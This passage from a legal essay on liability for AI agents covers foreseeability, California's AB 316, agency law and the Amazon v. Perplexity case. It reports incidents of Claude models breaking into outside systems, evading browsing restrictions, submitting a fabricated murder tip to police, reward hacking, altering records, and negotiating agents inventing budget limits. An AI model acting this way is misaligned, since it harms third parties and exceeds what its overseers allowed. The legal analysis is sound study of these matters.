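Calo's least obvious example was *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The passer-by did not have to prove what the warehouse had done wrong, because barrels do not normally fall out of carefully run warehouses. The doctrine also puts pressure on the defendant, who knows more about what happened, to explain it. But the claimant must first show that the defendant had "exclusive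 control" of the cause of the injury. Calo imagined a hospital where several robots help to diagnose and treat one patient. If she is harmed, a manufacturer and several programmers may share control, or perhaps nobody effectively has it.

Someone harmed by an AI agent faces the same difficulty. The developer controls the model, the deployer controls the standing instructions and permissions, the user sets the task, and a stranger's website may supply the text that misdirects the agent. But courts have relaxed the control condition before. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), which Calo cites, a patient woke from an operation with an injured shoulder. The California Supreme Court let him use the doctrine against the doctors and nurses together, although he could not say which of them had hurt him. A court could likewise apply it to a developer and a deployer together. Unlike the warehouse, they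 would have a log of every step to help explain what happened.

### Many hands

Balkin also preferred "emergence" to "autonomy", but he gave a broader account of where unpredictability comes from. Calo stressed the complexity of algorithms, including those that learn. Balkin added that different people write the operating system, the program that runs on it and the plug-ins that modify the program, and any of them may change their part after the sale. A bug may arise only when the parts combine. Machines connected to the Internet also constantly take in new data and updates, often without the owner's knowledge. A system can therefore surprise everyone even if no part of it learns. The more people who can improve a system, the harder it is for a victim to prove whose work caused the injury.

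Four incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, involved this kind of divided responsibility. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability that an outside partner had built. The models' instructions described a simulation without Internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open Internet. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic was also running the models without the safeguards against hacking that it includes in released versions. The owner of one of the systems could blame the partner that built the test, whoever misconfigured it, or Anthropic, whose model broke in, and each of them could fairly point to something that another had done.

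Balkin also predicted that people's arguments about emergence would depend on what they stood to gain or lose. The owner of a program that wrote a successful novel would play down its unpredictability to claim the copyright, but would emphasise that unpredictability if the program defamed somebody.

Sellers of AI agents have an obvious temptation to take credit for what their agents do well and disclaim responsibility for the harm they cause. A company may advertise an agent that can run a whole sales pipeline on its own, then tell a customer whose records it destroyed that nobody could have known what it would do. Or the company may blame the employee who was supposed to be watching the agent, a tactic that interested Elish. Balkin wanted the law to anticipate such opportunism and to allocate a machine's benefits and injuries consistently, but he did not work out a rule for doing so.

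### Foreseeing the kind of failure

The testing of AI models matters legally because a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not the exact accident. Developers now look for particular failures before they release a model and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers, among other topics, "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it properly, and the safety of agents that use a computer. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human who was acting for them. It did so to let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

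A developer that has published such a list would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen an agent altering a customer's records. The developer could still truthfully say that it did not know which customer's records an agent would alter, or when. Simple arithmetic shows why knowing that an agent might alter records may be enough.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. Someone who gives it ten tasks a week will wait about 19 years, on average, for the first mistake, and may reasonably think the agent never makes any. A deployer whose customers give it a million tasks should expect about 100 mistakes:

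1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

If the mistakes occur independently, there is about a 95% chance that the actual number will fall between about 80 and 120, and effectively no chance that it will be zero. Real mistakes may cluster more than this, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. Even so, the deployer can predict the total fairly well without knowing which customers will suffer.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or one in 10,000. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need dozens of them for one task. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a task that takes 50 completions has about a 0.5% chance of including such an act, or one in 200. A court would need to know whether a published rate is per completion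 or per task before relying on it.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports trials of destructive behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The rate was 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview and 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had written part of the model's output in advance, so these are not error rates for ordinary work.

The difference between the models may matter more to a court than any single percentage. A claimant who challenges a product's design often has to identify a reasonable alternative, and a rate that roughly halves from one model to another suggests that one was possible. But someone harmed by Opus 4.6 would have to show that the alternative was possible when Anthropic released that model. The federal rules of evidence also generally bar claimants from using an improvement made after the injury to prove that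 the earlier product was defective.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found frequent misbehaviour under other conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the institute's test, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left Internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

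By contrast, when Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, it found the four break-ins already described and nothing else as serious. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of Internet access, and Claude reviewed only 9.2 million of them more closely. A claimant's lawyer would prefer to quote 9 in 43, and a defendant's lawyer would prefer 4 in 481 million. The relevant figure is the rate under conditions most like those in which the harm occurred, which often nobody will have measured.

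A developer's precautions can also show what it expects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or gaining Internet access unexpectedly. When the program detects such an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A company that has built such a tool could hardly claim, after a later escape, that it had never imagined one. Using such evidence in court would give developers a reason to test and publish less, because careful testing and published findings give claimants better evidence. The legal test partly corrects for this because it depends on what a defendant could reasonably have expected, so a court can hold a careless developer to what a careful one would have discovered.

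### The false tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further incidents on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It attributed most of them to "persistence", as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reported. By this it meant that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

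On 18 July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a Philadelphia police form for tips from the public. The page contained no description of the killer, but the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

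The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quoted officials criticizing the delay.

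Whether Anthropic could have foreseen the tip depends on how broadly one describes it. The company had forbidden Claude to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything that could do damage. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's own account that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The prohibitions show that Anthropic expected the model might do unwanted things on real sites. Filling in forms is one of the most common things people do on the web, and a program that invents tasks for random pages will sooner or later find a form with real consequences. Described that broadly, the harm was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted that the page would be about a murder in Philadelphia.

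Anthropic's lawyers could describe the event more narrowly, arguing that the company had guarded against the harms it thought likely and that inventing a witness statement is a different kind of act from submitting a form. Lawyers were making this kind of argument about foreseeability long before computers. A narrower description makes it harder for the claimant to show that the harm was foreseeable, and the test does not specify how narrow the description should be. If the defendant has published its own categories of failure, they may help judges decide, because the defendant cannot easily reject descriptions it wrote.

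Nobody had an obvious claim for damages in this case, since the spam filter stopped the tip. Criminal law would also have been hard to apply. To convict someone of giving the police a false tip, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the person knew it was false, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew of the tip when Claude submitted it. Calo's lesser offence would not apply either, because submitting a web form cannot physically injure anybody.

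The next false tip would be easier to call foreseeable. Calo asked whether the law might hold owners responsible the second time their robot hurts someone, as it does with owners of dogs that have bitten before. After the incident, Anthropic turned off live Internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Another developer that ran the same experiment without checking for forms would have trouble explaining why it ignored a published warning.

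### California's AB 316

California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, the boldest form of the excuse that Balkin predicted. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced the measure, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in January 2025. The Senate amended it on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence would remain, according to the Legislature's floor analysis. The Assembly approved the amended bill by 78 votes to 0, as LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records, and it became law on 13 October. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

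The text now appears in California Civil Code section 1714.46. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence, so it can cover the developer, the deployer and the user of an agent. If a plaintiff alleges that the AI caused harm, none of them may assert that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of artificial intelligence includes systems that influence "physical or virtual environments", so the law, like Europe's, covers systems without a physical body.

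A final clause limits the law's effect. Defendants may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may still show that somebody else was at fault. Suppose an agent wipes a customer's hard drive. The deployer cannot defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent acted on its own. But it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the deletion, and that the developer's model was to blame. Because "it acted on its own" is so close to "nobody could have predicted it", a lawyer may be able to use much the same facts to make the permitted argument.

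Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Baker Botts called the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which fits the text better. The law creates no new liability, so a claimant must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. It limits the opportunism that worried Balkin but does not resolve his problem of many hands, and it explicitly preserves the foreseeability argument that Calo and Karnow expected to cause trouble. The published failure rates therefore matter more, because they are among the best evidence a claimant has against that argument.

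### Balloons and railways

Calo returned to liability in a paper with Veronica Paternolli at We Robot in 2026. They asked whether AI is more like a hot air balloon or a train, as Grossman reported in net.wars' *The railway and the balloon*. Nineteenth-century balloons were notoriously hard to control, and American law made balloonists strictly liable, so a balloonist who came down in somebody's garden had to pay, however careful he had been. Railways disrupted society far more but were more predictable, and a railway company was liable only if it had been negligent. Calo had already written in his 2015 article that railways arguably helped spread the negligence standard through the law.

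Foreseeability still matters under strict liability, as the best-known balloon case shows. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden and called for help, and a crowd broke through the fences to reach him. The crowd did most of the damage, but the court made the balloonist pay for all of it, partly because a descending balloon would naturally attract a crowd.

A single run of an AI agent is like a balloon flight, since the person who starts it cannot steer every step. A million runs are more like a railway, whose managers do not know which train will crash but can keep records, estimate the number of accidents and decide how much to spend on brakes. Deployers know more about how agents behave across many runs than about the single run that harms a victim.

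An example with invented figures shows why the choice matters. A company offers an agent that controls home heating. Once in 10,000 tasks, the agent leaves the heating off in a frost, and a pipe bursts and causes $2,000 of damage. Over a million tasks, that makes about 100 floods and $200,000 of damage. An extra check before each command would prevent all the floods.

American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. If the check costs 10 cents a task, or $100,000 in total, a reasonable company would use it, and a company that didn't would have to pay for the floods under either negligence or strict liability. If the check costs 50 cents a task, or $500,000 in total, a reasonable company could leave it out. The 100 householders would then bear their own losses under negligence, while under strict liability the company would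 pay the $200,000 and could recover it by charging 20 cents more for each task.

The main argument for strict liability is that the company knows roughly how many floods to expect and can spread the cost over all its customers, while the householder can do neither. Strict liability also means she does not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done to a model that its own makers do not fully understand. And it gives the company a reason to stop offering the agent for any use where the damage outweighs the benefit, even if more care would not reduce the damage.

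The case for negligence is stronger where a defendant has little control. Under strict liability, a small business that uses an agent, or a volunteer who wrote one of its tools, could face ruinous damages for a mistake that neither could have prevented. Balkin's worry that liability without fault might stifle a young industry also favours negligence. American law has also tended to reserve strict liability for activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. If developers can roughly halve the rate of destructive behaviour between one model and the next, better care and design evidently reduce the danger, which is a reason to judge developers by the care they took. Making only the commercial developer and deployer strictly liable could answer both concerns. The European directive partly does this, because it exempts non-commercial open-source software and applies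 to manufacturers instead of ordinary users, although it still requires a defect.

Calo and Karnow feared that nobody would be able to foresee what machines with emergent behavior did. The evidence now suggests that developers of AI agents sold in large numbers can often foresee the kind of failure, and sometimes roughly how often it will occur. But a foreseeable failure is not necessarily a negligent one, because a company may expect 100 mistakes and still have taken every reasonable precaution against them. The case for strict liability then rests less on the machine's unpredictability than on the view that whoever profits from an activity should pay for the losses it predictably causes. Calo's concern remains strongest where agents from different companies interact, as the two booksellers' programs did, because no single company can test the combination.

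Paternolli and Calo proposed that companies wanting the more lenient regime, negligence, should use agents to relieve people of "sludge", not mainly to replace workers and concentrate wealth. Sludge means the unpaid chores that businesses have passed on to their customers over the past 30 years, such as retrieving bank statements and proving that one is not a robot. The industry would thus earn leniency by being useful to the public. Grossman doubted that anyone would believe such a promise. She wrote that web browsers and search engines had arrived with similar promises and now serve their owners and developers.

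## Did earlier writers on software agents see further than robot lawyers?

Robot lawyers rarely wrote about acting on another person's behalf, such as by retrieving their bank statements, because they were more concerned with strangers a machine might injure. In the early 1990s, another group of writers began writing about programs that would trade and invest for an owner. They asked whether a contract binds an owner who has never read it, and whether anyone could safely trust a program with other people's money. An AI agent with a payment card raises both questions.

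The two groups overlapped. Karnow, the judge who doubted that tort law could handle robots that learn, had written about networked software twenty years earlier. Ian Kerr had worked on electronic commerce long before he helped found We Robot.

### Trustees, traders and intermediaries

Lawrence Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, the person who manages property for somebody else's benefit. He imagined the change coming gradually. At first a human trustee consults the program about investments. Later the program does so well that the human routinely follows its advice. Eventually somebody setting up a trust sees no reason to pay the human.

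Solum considered two main objections to making a program a trustee. The first was that a trustee who mismanages the property must make good the loss, and a program has no money of its own. Solum replied that insurance could cover this. The second was that a trustee must use judgement when circumstances change in ways the founder of the trust never imagined. He was more cautious about this objection, and considered leaving such questions to a human. Both objections still apply when a user gives an agent a budget, which is a similar arrangement on a small scale.

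Karnow's *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) examined compensation in more depth. He expected programs to pass code and data among many computers, so that a disaster might result from a combination nobody had written, and trying to identify who had caused it would be hopeless. He proposed that developers submit programs for inspection to a "Turing Registry", which would estimate each program's risks and charge a matching premium. If a program later played a part in a loss, the registry would pay the victim regardless of fault. Karnow also warned, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that people would be tempted to treat such programs as independent legal entities and so absolve the humans involved.

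Tom Allen and Robin Widdison took up the contract question in *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996). A contract traditionally needs two parties who intend to deal with each other. If a computer composes an offer that no human has seen, its owner's intention is hard to establish. The law could recognise the computer as a person, or it could treat whatever the computer sends as the owner's own message. The second option is simpler, but it relies on the fiction that the owner meant terms he could not have predicted. The law could also relax the requirement, so that the owner need not have intended each offer.

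In *Spirits in the Material World* (1999), Kerr suggested borrowing only the agency law rules on when an agent's dealings bind the principal to a third party. A legislature could apply those rules to software without calling it a person. The rules on what a principal and an agent owe each other would be harder to apply, because they assume two persons who have made an agreement. In 2004 Kerr wrote about the bots that online businesses used to extract information from consumers, in an article that Calo later cited in a footnote. A program that seems to be helping a customer may be working for somebody else, which is now one of the main worries about AI agents.

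The fullest treatment is *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) by Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer. They wanted courts to apply agency law to programs. If a program is only a tool, its owner is liable for all its mistakes, including those the other side could easily have spotted. Under agency law, the owner would have to honour only what fell within the program's authority. Chopra and White thought the case for this grew stronger as programs became more autonomous.

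The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* had already taken the opposite position in 2006. One of its comments describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it adds "at present". Kolt points out that the comment cites a single article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. That same year, Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting, compared such programs to a typewriter, a calculator and a fax machine.

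### What the statutes settled

By then, American legislators had dealt with the narrowest of these questions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to a message without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

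Congress passed a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, on the condition that the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that under these statutes, the decision to deploy a program for transactions supplies the intention a contract needs. That is close to the relaxed requirement Allen and Widdison had discussed.

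In 2003, the sponsors of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on which American states base their rules for sales of goods, added a provision on electronic agents. It was part of a package of amendments that no state adopted as a whole, and the sponsors withdrew the package in 2011. The withdrawal made little difference to the law on electronic agents because the 1999 act already covered sales of goods.

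The 1999 act uses the term "electronic agent" but does not import agency law. Its commentary treats the program as a tool, and the act has no rule for a tool that doesn't follow instructions. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can cancel if the program offered no chance to correct the error, provided he acts promptly and returns whatever he received. Someone whose own program makes the mistake has no matching right under the act and must rely on the general law.

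The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) covers unexpected actions by automated systems. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system to carry it out. An unexpected result alone does not change this. But under another article, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

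### A $500 limit and a $900 room

Agency law covers disobedience in more detail. An agent has *actual authority* to do something when the principal's words or conduct lead it to reasonably believe that the principal wants it done. It has *apparent authority* when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. An agent can therefore bind a principal while breaking the principal's instructions.

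Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book a hotel room and spend at most $500. The agent accepts a non-refundable $900 offer from a hotel that doesn't know about the limit.

If the law treated the program like a human agent, the program would have no actual authority for this booking, because "at most $500" leaves nothing to interpret. A looser instruction would make the case harder. Kolt explains that under the *Restatement*, an agent must interpret instructions reasonably and must sometimes ask what the principal meant. "Around $500" might cover $540. "Get the best room you can" might cover $900, and Gervais and Nay argue that a principal who gives such a broad mandate should bear the risk of how the agent uses it.

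The user may still have to pay because of apparent authority. She gave the agent her card and the login to her hotel account, and if that reasonably led the hotel to think the agent could book the room, she owes $900. Her private limit does not change this if the hotel could not have known about it. If the agent had typed "our budget is $500" into the hotel's chat window, the hotel would have had reason to doubt its authority, and she would probably owe nothing.

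This analysis assumes the hotel knew it was dealing with an agent. But an agent that works through the user's browser and account may look exactly like the user. The hotel would then have no belief about an agent's authority, and a court would more naturally treat the click as the user's own.

The user also owes $900 if the agent is a tool, as the 1999 act's drafters assumed. Her best hope is the law of mistake, which may release her if the hotel had reason to know that something had gone wrong. The hotel would have no such reason if the room normally costs $900, but it should have noticed if the room normally costs $90 and the agent accepted an extra zero. UNCITRAL's model law would probably lead to the same answers, since it also depends on what the hotel should have known.

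So the user is bound under the tool theory and probably under apparent authority, but not if a court looks only at actual authority. The larger difference from a human agent is that neither the user nor the hotel can collect anything from a program. A human who overspent would owe the user compensation, perhaps the extra $400. If the user were not bound, the hotel could claim against the human for wrongly implying that he had authority. If the hotel could resell the room for only $600, it could demand the $300 shortfall from him.

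The user might sue the deployer instead, but her contract may exclude the claim, and the economic loss rule will usually bar her from suing in negligence.

Suppose the agent chose this hotel because the hotel pays the deployer a 10% commission, or $90. Human agents owe a *duty of loyalty*, which requires them to act for the principal's benefit. According to Kolt, they may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for themselves or anyone else. A human agent who secretly took the $90 would normally have to hand it over to the user. Here the deployer received the money and the program received nothing, and building or renting out a program does not by itself make a company its customers' agent.

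### Does the agent intend anything?

A court can decide who pays for the room without deciding what the program intended, because American courts judge contracts by outward behaviour. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), which Gervais and Nay discuss, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The Virginia court held him to the sale because a reasonable person would have taken his words and conduct seriously.

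Other rules do depend on a state of mind. Suppose the agent, while bargaining, falsely tells the hotel that a rival has offered a room for $450, and the hotel lowers its price. The hotel can probably cancel the contract, because even an innocent misstatement can be enough if it was important. But to win damages for fraud, the hotel generally has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and the user knew nothing about the statement.

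Chopra and White would let the law treat the program as if it had the knowledge. They relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals when this is the best way to predict what it will do. People do this when they say a chess computer wants to protect its queen. Calo objected that Chopra and White had given no test for when such descriptions would help the law. A description may predict a machine's next move well without helping to decide who should pay for the damage. Balkin was willing to allow talk of a machine's intentions as a legal fiction.

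In 2024 Ian Ayres and Balkin took a firmer line in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They pointed out that the law already has two ways of dealing with entities that lack intentions. It can ascribe an intention to them, or it can ignore intentions and apply an objective standard, usually reasonableness. They also argued that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. On this approach, the hotel's lawyer would ask whether the people who built and used the agent took reasonable care to stop it from inventing rival offers.

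Gervais and Nay think this underestimates how artificial legal intent already is. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore propose treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while always attributing that conduct to a human or a company. They partly answer Calo's demand for a test by offering factors for deciding when to treat conduct as intentional, including how autonomously the system acted.

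They support the proposal with two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a working web server despite obstacles in the test environment, including missing software, failed file permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents always reached agreement, and they repeatedly bluffed, citing budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

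The server experiment is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. A court infers purpose from persistence when it does not know what a person was trying to do. The agent was given its goal at the start, so the result mainly shows that it kept to its instructions. Claude Code also built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering. The bluffing matters more in practice, because a company that deploys a negotiating agent can no longer easily say that it never expected one to lie.

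Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (September 2026) raise the opposite objection in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*. They argue that words such as "intent", "trust" and "decision" describe people who have a personal history and can answer for what they do. When an organisation uses these words about software, it can shift responsibility from the humans who configured the software to an agent that cannot bear it, which they call "institutional responsibility laundering". They would replace "decision" with "output selection" and link every such output to a named human.

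Lasser-Chere and colleagues criticise the wording of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". They think this wording points regulators towards what the system meant, when regulators should ask what a given configuration produced and who configured it. But they acknowledge that the Act does not require the company to have intended significant harm, which weakens the example. They also admit that they cannot show that different words would have led to different engineering. California's AB 316 deals with their main worry more directly, because defendants there can still say that an agent "decided" something but cannot use that as a defence.

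The two 2026 papers use different vocabulary, but under both proposals a human or an organisation would answer for the agent. Their practical disagreement over intent is about who that should be. Gervais and Nay cite the agency rule that a principal may be liable for an agent's misrepresentations even if the principal did not know about them. In the hotel example, that rule could make the user liable for a lie she never asked for and could not have prevented. Ayres and Balkin would hold responsible whoever failed to take reasonable care, which would more often be the developer or deployer. Theirs is the better rule for a consumer's agent. The case for attributing the lie to the principal is stronger when a company sends its own agent to bargain with customers, because the company can test the agent first.

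### Agency law as a checklist

Most current writers do not ask courts to declare that an AI agent is an agent in law. Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when one party acts for another. For example, a human agent must tell the principal facts the principal would want to know. Applying that duty to an AI agent requires a way to find out what the system "knows", which is still a research problem.

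Under another rule, a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has given some sign of consent, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. AutoGPT, an AI agent released in 2023, could already create other agents to help with a task. If the hotel-booking agent hands the payment to a second program, the user may not know that the second program exists or whether it received the $500 limit. Kolt recommends identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, and records of what it does, partly so that people can trace these chains of delegation.

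Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, but they look to engineering for most of the remedies. Desai is a law professor and Riedl a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. Like the permissions in the flight-booking example, a $500 limit built into the payment interface would stop the $900 booking, a certainty that no contract with a human agent gives a principal.

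They add that developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests and build agents that explain a plan before carrying it out, so that the user can catch mistakes. Such an explanation would have helped the *Washington Post* columnist in one of their footnotes, whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

The engineering approach works best for limits that can be stated as a number or a list, and it depends on the agent using an interface that enforces them. An agent that clicks through a shop's ordinary web pages avoids any limits in the shop's API, although a cap set by the card issuer would still stop the payment. A spending cap also does not stop an agent from spending $480 at the hotel that pays the best commission. Desai and Riedl found that computer science's own theory of agents left out the duty of loyalty and the problem of conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include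 loyalty in training.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers keep extensive but hidden and incomplete influence over AI agents while the agents are supposedly acting for users. She calls these developers "shadow principals" and says that current agency law cannot deal with them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has set it to favour shops that share their revenue. The developer can do this through standing instructions and tools that the user never sees.

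Her argument exposes a weakness in the older literature. Most earlier writers pictured an owner, a program and a third party, and supposed that the program served the owner unless it malfunctioned. Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000 that a computer, outside science fiction, "will not embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt quotes her to show how far the technology has advanced since. Even if Radin had been right, the owner would still need protection from the company behind the program. Lee would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover the company's influence rather than abandon agency law, and Kerr's article on shopping bots is a loose precedent for her proposal.

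In 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would regulate agents' authority directly. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and to work under a user's authorisation that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. Another provision would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work out which technical standards agents should use to prove their identity to online platforms.

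Those standards could change the answer in the hotel case. If the hotel's system could check the user's authorisation automatically and find the $500 limit, the hotel could no longer reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to spend $900. The agent's apparent authority would then match its actual authority, and the user would not be bound.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important American case on shopping agents so far concerns whether they may use a store's website at all. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet with an agent that can buy things on Amazon for its users. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the agent from making purchases on Amazon's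 site during the case.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in the sense of those laws. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, in the court's view, the user accessed the servers, not Perplexity. The court also said that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

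Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, so Perplexity's agent may shop on Amazon for now. The ruling concerned only the temporary order, and the lawsuit itself was still continuing in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

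The court's reasoning fits the *Restatement*'s view of a program as the instrument of the person who uses it. That helps users who want to send an agent wherever they could go themselves, but it could hurt them in a dispute over a purchase. If it is the user who enters the shop, a seller will say that she also bought the $900 room. Hacking laws and contract law have different purposes, and a court does not have to treat "access" and "agreement" alike, but sellers can now quote an appeals court in support of their argument.

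The ruling also treats Perplexity as secondary, although the company designed the agent and can change how it behaves. That may be right for deciding who gained access to a server, but it would be a poor way to decide who should pay when the agent chooses badly.

### An agent that cannot pay

Agency law works on humans partly because they have something to lose. A principal can offer a commission for good work, dismiss an agent who disobeys, and sue one who causes a loss. Kolt explains why these methods largely fail with software. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Neither fines nor bonuses motivate a program, and many of its failures come from incompetence, which rewards can't fix. The user can switch the agent off, but by then it has already paid the hotel $900 of her money.

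Giving the program its own money would not solve this. A developer could train an agent to protect its funds, but, as the Australian scholar Matthew Oliver observed, its interests would then conflict with the user's. The law of agency exists largely to control such conflicts. A separate fund could compensate victims even if the agent were not trained to protect it, as Solum's insurance would have done. Such a fund would not require making the program a legal person.

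Oliver also found a perverse incentive, which Kolt takes up. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had. If courts applied that rule to software, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. Kolt would instead ask which of the companies and people involved could have prevented the harm, and which can afford to put it right. He also points to the rule that makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. That rule transfers well to developers and deployers, who do all three.

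Karnow's registry looks better now than it may have in 1996. If an agent overspends by $400 once in every 10,000 bookings, a deployer could cover the loss by adding 4 cents to each booking, much as the heating company could with its burst pipes. A premium that rises with the number of mistakes would also give the developer a reason to reduce them, since the developer is a company and, unlike the agent, cares about money.

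For agents that shop, book and negotiate, the earlier writers on software agents did see further than the robot lawyers. They understood that a program can cause legal trouble without a body, they separated the owner's instructions from what an outsider could reasonably believe, and some saw early that the program's lack of assets would be a problem. Calo's idea of embodiment is little help to the user with the $900 room. But the earlier writers started from a willing owner and a willing trading partner, and many people harmed by an agent are neither. The Philadelphia police had no dealings with Claude before it sent them a false tip. For them, the tort lawyers' questions about emergence and foreseeability are more useful than any rule about authority.

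Neither tradition had a ready rule for a developer who steers an agent while it works for someone else. The most promising course is to take the duties agency law sets for human agents and impose them on the companies that build and run the software. In the hotel case, the deployer would then owe the user the extra $400 and would have to disclose its $90 commission or give it up.

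## Do people respond to a text-only agent as they do to a robot?

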